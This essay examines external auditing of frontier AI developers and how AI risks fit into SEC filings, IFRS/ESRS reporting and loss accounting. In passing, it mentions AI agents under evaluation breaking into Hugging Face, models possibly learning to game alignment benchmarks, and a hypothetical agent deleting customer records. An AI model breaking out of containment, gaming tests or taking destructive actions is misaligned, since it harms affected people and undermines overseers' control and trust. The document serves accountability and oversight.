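The argument for having auditors examine the whole company is that a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at OpenAI, so an audit limited to products on sale would probably have missed the danger.

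Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement that six companies made with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

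Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires. The objection is sound, although Desai's firm sells assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements. One company could keep the promise with a three-week AAL-1 review and another with many months of work at AAL-2. The sentence "we have engaged an external AI safety auditor" may well appear in annual reports early in 2027, but readers will not be able to tell from it alone what the auditor examined or found.

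Others want governments to do part of the checking. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside evaluation by developers and qualified third parties. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and notes that the AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Compulsory access would stop a developer from refusing an unwelcome test, though investors would benefit only if the government published the results.

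### Whether claims about losing control can be verified

In September 2026 Cotra argued that talk of verifying and auditing was putting "the cart before the horse", at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims are vaguely worded, but the more basic problem is that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Nobody can say with confidence how dangerous models will be even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Cotra added that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

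Cotra accepts that third parties may eventually verify safety cases and commitments. For now, Cotra wants these third parties to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing the evidence. Cotra's example is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR, where Cotra works. METR published its methods and much of its evidence, but not its prompts or code.

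In assurance terms, Cotra's point is that the criteria do not yet exist. One answer is that auditing can help create them. Brundage and colleagues, writing eight months earlier, wanted auditors to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and expected companies, auditors and regulators to refine the criteria through use. Similarly, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, California's frontier AI law is meant both to let government bodies check companies' claims and to produce evidence for future policies, so checking can begin before the science is complete.

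Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* is closer to Cotra's position. It favours reports on the level of risk, reviewed by third parties who have no conflict of interest and can see what the company redacted. The reviewers would comment on the risk and on whether the redactions hid important evidence. An investor would get an expert's reasoned judgement, which is useful but weaker than a conclusion based on agreed criteria.

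Whether a practitioner can check a claim about loss of control depends on how the company words it. A practitioner could check "Every frontier training job can be halted from a central system" against a list of jobs and some trial halts. They could also check "No model under test reached the internet without permission in 2026", given complete logs and a definition of unauthorized access. They could not check "Our models are unlikely to resist human control". Cotra's objection is convincing against that last claim but gives no reason to leave the first two unchecked. Investors could, however, mistake assurance on the halt system for assurance that the models are under control.

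Where a conclusion would go too far, accountants can also use an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out specified steps and reports the facts without an overall opinion. The practitioner might report triggering 50 trial halts, 49 of which stopped the job within a minute. This fits Cotra's preference for evidence over verdicts, but the client agrees to the steps in advance, whereas Cotra wants investigators to be free to follow unexpected leads.

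### Independence, expertise and liability

#### Independence

Accountants' ethical rules require independence of mind, meaning that nothing compromises the practitioner's judgement, and independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable outsider would not suspect that the practitioner's judgement was compromised. AI evaluators can have difficulty meeting both requirements.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko quotes the AI auditor Maurice Chiodo's warning that evaluators who join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and giving them that access while keeping them at a distance is difficult. Amodei would let the evaluators publish their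 findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but could not redact material merely because it was unfavourable. Outsiders would have to trust the company's explanation of each redaction unless someone else could see the full text.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The last condition is necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator on a fixed fee, or no fee, may still fear that a developer will respond to a harsh report by denying it access to the next model.

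Accounting rules treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist auditors could stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. They want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding, which could reduce this dependence.

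Evaluators can also lose the appearance of independence for reasons other than money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Investors would want to know about such ties, just as they would if an evaluator's staff owned shares in the developer, even though the ties do not show that a finding is wrong.

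#### Expertise

Few people can judge whether a biology test would reveal a dangerous ability in an AI model, and fewer also know how to run an assurance engagement. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. An accounting firm can hire specialists, but the international standard requires the partner in charge to understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors.

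Many of the experts hold shares in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, provided the disclosures reach the investors who rely on the report.

#### Liability

Practitioners work more carefully if they can be sued for a careless conclusion, but the possible losses can far exceed their fees. If a company includes an expert's report in a prospectus with the expert's consent, section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue the expert over a material error in the report. The expert can defend the case by proving that it investigated reasonably. A loss of 1 per cent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised would be $813 million, more than 1,300 times the highest estimated fee for an AAL-1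 audit.

A small non-profit could not pay such a claim, and a large accounting firm might respond by giving very narrow conclusions, as some auditors of online platforms already do. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. This condition matters because full immunity would remove much of an auditor's reason to be careful, but it is hard to apply until the profession agrees on what best practice is.

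### How long a conclusion lasts

A conclusion about a model's behaviour can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model, its filters or the tools it can use. An audit opinion on the 2026 accounts does not become outdated in this way, because the year is over and its transactions will not change. Nor does a conclusion that the board reviewed AI risk in each quarter of 2026.

By the time a company files its annual report, a practitioner's conclusion about an AI model may no longer apply to the version customers are using. If the practitioner finishes testing on 1 October and the developer updates the model every three weeks, it will have been updated seven times before the company files its 10-K on 26 February. More frequent tests would narrow the gap but not close it. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and a certification company that includes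 quarterly retesting of AI agents. At the same rate, a customer could still receive four updates between tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the behaviour of live systems automatically. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse when one of them materially changed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. Giving a chatbot access to a new tool should probably end a conclusion about cyberattacks, but changing its greeting plainly shouldn't.

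Until such monitoring exists, a company that cites an assurance report should give the version, the date and the changes since. With invented details, the disclosure could read:

> An independent practitioner gave limited assurance that version 4.1 of our assistant met our published accuracy protocol on 1 October 2026. We have since updated the assistant seven times, and one update allowed it to issue refunds. The practitioner has not examined any of these updates.

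## Where AI disclosures fit in filings and accounts

Most of what a company might tell investors about AI fits under an existing heading in the annual report. An AI failure may also require an entry in the accounts, but the accounting rules exclude many of the events that matter most for safety.

### AI under the existing 10-K items

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee would place AI under Items 101, 103, 106 and 303 of Regulation S-K. The draft quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* omits Item 105 (risk factors), although companies mention AI there more often than in their business descriptions. The table below includes Item 105 and draws mainly on the text of the items in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100 — Business*.

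| AI information | Existing place | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Products that use AI, reliance on a purchased model | Item 101, business | Good, if material |
| Cost of complying with AI laws, effects on staff | Item 101 | Good, if material |
| Lawsuits, and cases that a government is known to be planning | Item 103, legal proceedings | Good for large cases |
| Possible AI failures | Item 105, risk factors | Good, but the company need not describe its response |
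| Theft of a model, break-ins to AI systems | Item 106, cybersecurity | Good |
| AI's effect on results, spending on computing | Item 303, MD&A | Good |
| Board oversight of AI | Item 407, usually in the proxy statement | Partial, since the item covers risk oversight in general |
| Deployment controls | Item 101, if customers buy the product because of them | Weak |
| Safety test results, containment failures, audit findings | None | Only if needed to explain something else |
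| Harm to outsiders that costs the company little | None | None |

Item 101 covers resources that are material to the business and gives raw materials and patents as examples. A bank could reasonably treat a licensed model as another such resource. The version for smaller companies mentions the names of principal suppliers, but the main version does not, so a large bank can describe its dependence on a model without naming the supplier. Crowell & Moring gives some of the committee's examples, such as an airline explaining how AI influences its prices.

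Item 103 allows a company to omit a claim that is mainly for damages if the amount is no more than 10 per cent of its current assets (cash and assets it expects to turn into cash within about a year). A company with $4 billion of current assets could therefore omit a $90 million claim over a faulty AI system. But it must add together claims that raise largely the same issues, so five such claims over one fault, worth $450 million in total, would exceed its $400 million limit.

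Pollution cases have a much lower threshold. A company must describe a government pollution case if it might have to pay $300,000 or more, though it can choose a higher threshold of up to $1 million. Cases under California's frontier AI law have no equivalent threshold, so a large company could leave out a $2 million case as immaterial.

Item 105 discourages generic risk factors, such as a warning that AI is changing quickly. A company that includes them anyway must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the risk factor discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must also summarise the main risks in no more than two pages. In a filing like Anthropic's, this summary helps readers see which of the many risks the company considers most important. Jones Day reports that SEC leaders have suggested standardised baseline risks as one way to shorten risk factors. A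 standard list could cover the AI warnings that every company repeats and make the specific ones easier to find.

#### A precedent for counting safety events

US securities law already requires companies that operate mines to publish safety figures, whether or not each figure is material. Under Item 104, which Congress ordered in the Dodd-Frank Act, they must report the number of serious safety violations, imminent-danger orders and deaths at each mine. A similar item for frontier developers could cover containment escapes and emergency halts, which now have no item of their own in the 10-K.

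The comparison is weak because most of the mining figures come from a federal inspectorate, which decides what counts as a violation, whereas AI developers would be counting their own escapes. A developer with poor monitoring would therefore report fewer escapes than a careful competitor. A count would be much more useful if an outside body set the definitions and could inspect the records.

### When an AI failure becomes a number

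US companies account for possible losses under ASC 450, the standard on contingencies. Companies that use international accounting standards follow IAS 37, which covers provisions (liabilities of uncertain timing or amount). Under both, the cause of the loss must already exist at the end of the financial year. The company then considers how likely payment is and whether it can estimate the amount.

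Suppose a software company's AI agent deletes business customers' records in November 2026. At the end of December, the company's lawyers think it is 80 per cent likely that the company will have to pay compensation. They expect the total to be between $40 million and $90 million, with no amount more likely than another.

Under US rules, the company records a loss if it is "probable", meaning likely to occur. If no amount in the range is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest, $40 million. It also discloses in the notes that it could lose up to $50 million more. Under IAS 37, "probable" means more likely than not, and the company records the midpoint of a range like this one:

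($40 million + $90 million) ÷ 2 = $65 million

The 80 per cent probability determines whether the company records a loss but does not reduce the amount recorded, so neither figure is the expected loss, which is 80 per cent of $65 million, or $52 million.

If the company made a profit of $1 billion before this charge, the charge equals 4 per cent of profit under US rules and 6.5 per cent under IAS 37, on either side of the 5 per cent rule of thumb for materiality. If the company settles for $75 million the following year, it records another $35 million under US rules and $10 million under IAS 37. An investor who compares two companies' AI losses without checking which standard each uses could easily conclude that the one reporting under US rules had been more careful.

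The two standards differ even more when the chance of paying is lower. ASC 450 gives no percentage for "likely", but accountants often read it as roughly 70 per cent or more.

| Chance of having to pay | ASC 450 | IAS 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Record $40 million, disclose up to $50 million more | Record $65 million |
| 60% | Probably record nothing, disclose the range | Record $65 million |
| 30% | Record nothing, disclose the range | Record nothing, disclose the possible liability |
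| 1% | Nothing | Nothing |

Even when a company records an amount for a legal claim, readers may not be able to find it. A separate entry of $40 million for the deleted records would show the customers' lawyers that the company expects to pay at least that much, so companies often report one total for all legal claims. IAS 37 also allows a company, in extremely rare cases, to withhold details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute.

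One lawsuit over AI can affect several parts of an annual report. *Corporate Litigation Reporting Obligations* (Stern, Rugani and Fine, 2021), a chapter for litigators, covers legal proceedings, MD&A, risk factors and the recording of losses as separate parts of annual reporting. Companies don't have to repeat everything in full each time, because Item 103, on legal proceedings, now permits cross-references. The SEC proposed allowing them because the item overlaps with US accounting rules, according to Manatt's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes for Business Description, Legal Proceedings and Risk Factors*.

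### Write-downs of AI systems

A failure can also make an asset worth less than the amount in the accounts. The company may then have to write the asset down, which accountants call impairment. Suppose the deleted records force the software company to restrict an internal AI system that it carries at $30 million. The company now expects the system to bring in $32 million over its remaining life. That money is worth $26 million today after discounting for the delay, and nobody would buy the system.

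Under US rules for this kind of asset, the company first compares the $30 million with the undiscounted $32 million. Because the $30 million is lower, the company records no write-down. Under the international standard, IAS 36, the company compares the $30 million with the discounted $26 million and records a loss of $4 million.

Frontier developers may have little to write down when they abandon a model. They generally treat training costs as research spending, which reduces profit in the year they spend the money. A developer that abandons a $2 billion model because it proves too dangerous to release may therefore record almost no loss at that point. The $2 billion is already in past expenses, reported in the same way as the cost of a successful model.

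### Contracts for computing power

Companies generally do not record a promise to buy computing services as a liability until the supplier provides the services. But if the contract is a lease, meaning it gives the company control of particular machines, the company records an asset and a liability once the machines are available for its use. Two developers with similar computing capacity can therefore report very different amounts of debt.

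MD&A partly fills the gap. Item 303 requires a company to disclose its material cash requirements, including commitments for capital expenditure, along with the expected source of the money and the purpose of the spending, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize and Enhance Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020). The same reform removed the table of contractual obligations, as Gibson Dunn notes. That table showed how much fell due in each period. It would help investors now, because Anthropic's $750 billion in computing commitments would be harder to meet if most of it fell due within three years than if it were spread over 15. Strauss and colleagues found that companies also use Form 8-K to report important AI agreements, including computing contracts, but those filings describe one deal at a time.

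These contracts affect safety because they make it expensive to stop training. Suppose a developer must pay $500 million a month for computing and uses half of it to train its most advanced models. If it halts that training for 12 days after a containment failure and the machines sit idle, it pays about $100 million for computing it doesn't use. The accounts would include this in ordinary computing costs, so investors would learn of the halt and its cost only if the developer described them in MD&A.

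A longer halt could produce a separate loss under IAS 37. For example, the developer might still have to pay $600 million under a contract that would now bring in only $450 million, with cancellation costing $200 million. It would then record a loss of $150 million, because keeping the contract would cost less than cancelling it. US rules have no general equivalent, so an American company would usually record the cost over time, or when it ended the contract or stopped using the capacity.

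Safety controls can also raise costs permanently. Item 303 covers known events that are reasonably likely to change the relationship between costs and revenues, such as future increases in the cost of labour or materials, according to Pillsbury's *Amendments to Reg S-K Items Annexes*. Monitoring that adds 20 per cent to a developer's computing needs, as OpenAI's does, is a good candidate for disclosure under Item 303.

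### What never reaches the accounts

If an engineer had stopped the software company's agent a minute before it deleted anything, the company would owe no compensation and would record nothing in its accounts. But the agent would be just as likely to try again, so the near miss would be almost as useful as the accident for estimating future losses.

The accounts also exclude losses from failures that have not happened yet, however likely they are. If the company knows in December that its agent has a 90 per cent chance of deleting customers' records the following spring, it records no loss for the old year, because nobody has a claim yet. If the agent deletes the records in January, before the company publishes its accounts, the notes may have to describe the event, but the loss generally belongs to the new year.

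US rules also exclude some harm that has already occurred. A company need not disclose a possible loss if the people affected have shown no sign of knowing they might have a claim, unless they will probably make one. In the earlier example, the 200,000 job applicants' $300 million of lost earnings would not appear in the vendor's accounts, even in a note, unless the vendor expected the applicants to learn that software had rejected them.

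### Checking the narrative against the accounts

The SEC staff's manual, reproduced in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations*, describes MD&A as "a narrative explanation of the financial statements", so the explanation and the figures should agree. If the software company has recorded $40 million for the deleted records, it should not write in its risk factors that its agents "could" harm customers' data.

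Other conflicts are harder to notice. Suppose a developer owns $12 billion of AI servers and spreads the cost over six years, at $2 billion a year, but warns in its risk factors that new chips make old ones uncompetitive within four years. Spreading the cost over four years instead would raise the annual expense to $3 billion and lower annual profit by $1 billion. The company may have a good reason for using six years, such as moving older servers to less demanding work, but it should disclose that reason.

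An auditor who examines the six-year assumption should notice this conflict. A company can likewise make its claims about safety tests easier to check by linking them to something in the accounts, such as the cost of a delayed launch or the number of customers who received refunds.

### IFRS S1 and the revised ESRS

The international and European sustainability standards have no AI topic, but companies can fit AI into their structure more easily than into Regulation S-K. Partnership on AI maps AI to both sets of standards. Under IFRS S1, a company can report AI as a separate risk or opportunity or as part of another topic. Under the revised ESRS, if AI creates a material impact, risk or opportunity that no topical standard covers in enough detail, the company must add its own "entity-specific" disclosures. It can present these under a separate AI topic or within an existing one.

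| AI information | IFRS S1 | Revised ESRS |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the board and managers | Governance | Governance, under ESRS 2 |
| Dependence on a supplier, revenue from high-risk uses | Strategy | Strategy, under ESRS 2 |
| How the company tests and controls its systems | Risk management | Policies and actions for the AI topic |
| Error rates, incidents, audit results | Metrics and targets | Metrics the company defines itself |
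| Harm to applicants or customers | Only if it could affect the company's prospects | Covered if the harm itself is material |
| Near miss or containment failure | Only if it changes the risk to the company's prospects | Also covered if the potential harm is material |

The ESRS can therefore cover the rejected applicants and the near miss, which have no clear place in a 10-K. But different companies' incident totals may not be comparable. One company might define an AI incident as any wrong answer that a customer reports, and another as any event that injures someone, and both could be following the standard.

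Companies that apply IFRS S1 must also consider the SASB Standards, which list topics and metrics for 77 industries. These standards date from 2018 and have no AI topic either. An AI topic for each industry would probably improve comparability more than a single general one, because a bank and a hospital need to measure different errors.

### When the risky model belongs to a supplier

A company's accounts cover the company and the businesses it controls. An insurer that rents a claims model from a developer records the fees but has no model on its balance sheet. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, the insurer's accounts don't change until the fault costs the insurer money.

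When a listed company owns part of an AI developer, its accounts add little information about the developer's AI risks. Suppose the company owns 25 per cent of the developer and has significant influence over it but not control. If the developer records a $400 million loss for an AI failure, the investor's profit falls by $100 million. The investor normally reports that amount in a single line, combined with its share of the developer's other results, and may not explain what caused the loss.

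Narrative rules reach further. The cybersecurity item also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, so the insurer has to consider a rented model. IFRS S1 and the ESRS extend to the value chain, including suppliers and customers. Partnership on AI suggests that companies explain where risks concentrate along that chain, such as in the source of the training data or in reliance on one model provider.

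The insurer can't describe tests it has never seen, and copying the developer's claims into its own filing would make it answerable for them. It makes sense for the developer to report on the model and for the insurer to report what it uses the model for, what the model may do without approval, and how the insurer would manage without it. This arrangement works badly when the developer is private and publishes no filing. The insurer should then at least tell investors which information it asked for and did not receive.

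Naming the supplier also helps investors spot shared risks. If 40 of the 100 companies in a fund rely on the same model, one fault could hurt all 40 at once. None of the 40 can see this on its own, and the fund can see it only if the companies disclose whose model they use.

### Machine-readable tags

Companies must already tag their cybersecurity disclosures under Item 106. Some of the SEC's tags mark a block of text, and others record a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the company hires outside assessors.

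If filings had tags for AI, companies would label their own text, and researchers would rely less on keyword searches and language models to find and classify it. A supplier tag could use the standard identification codes that many companies already have, and would let a fund find its 40 companies that depend on a given supplier in minutes.

Compulsory tags would make it obvious when a company has left out a supplier's name, which a language model can't recover from the filing. The objection that language models now read filings well enough to make tags unnecessary is partly true for narrative text, and the models will improve.

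A more serious objection is that tags make different things look the same. If two banks both tag an error rate of 1 per cent, but one counts wrong answers and the other counts only complaints, software will rank them as equal. With yes-or-no tags, companies also get credit for having a committee, however little it does. The SEC should start with a few facts whose meaning is clear, such as the supplier, the date of an incident and the amount the company recorded for it. It should add tags for error rates and safety scores only once companies measure them in the same way.

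### A separate AI section or the existing items

Cybersecurity disclosure has followed both approaches. According to the SEC, its staff's 2011 guidance pointed companies to risk factors, MD&A, the business description, legal proceedings and disclosure controls, a list similar to the committee's for AI. The SEC added a separate item for cybersecurity in 2023.

Adding AI to existing items takes companies less work than writing a separate AI section, because they already have staff and procedures for each item. It makes more work for readers, since an analyst who compares 50 banks might have to find and read 250 passages, five for each bank, instead of 50 sections.

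| | Existing items | Separate section | Existing items with an AI index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to companies | Low | Higher, with some repetition | Slightly above existing items |
| Cost to readers | High | Low | Low |
| Comparability | Poor | Better, if companies use the same definitions | Somewhat better than existing items |
| Test results and containment failures | Mostly missing | Covered, if the section requires them | Mostly missing |

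A separate section also has less obvious drawbacks. Lawyers tend to fill a compulsory heading even when the company has little to say, so a small retailer might produce a page of boilerplate about its chatbot. Jones Day reports that the SEC's leaders criticise "regulation by shaming", their term for rules that push companies to adopt a particular governance practice by making them disclose whether they have it. An item on board oversight of AI would draw the same criticism.

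The SEC's climate rules suggest that an equally extensive set of AI disclosure rules would be an easy target for rescission. The SEC adopted the climate rules in March 2024 and proposed on 29 May 2026 to rescind them all. They would have created a separate set of items, from 1500 to 1508, for governance, strategy, risk management, targets, emissions, attestation and tagging, and would also have required climate information in the financial statements, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that they never took effect, so companies' SEC reporting duties should not change in practice. AI guidance under the existing items would be less exposed, because those items serve many other purposes.

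Companies that only use AI would probably do best to report on it under the existing items and add a half-page index. The index would give the company's definition of AI, name its main model suppliers and link to every passage on AI in the filing, including the notes to the accounts. Any company could add one now without waiting for the SEC. Frontier developers need a short separate item limited to safety test results, containment failures and serious near misses, which have no place elsewhere.
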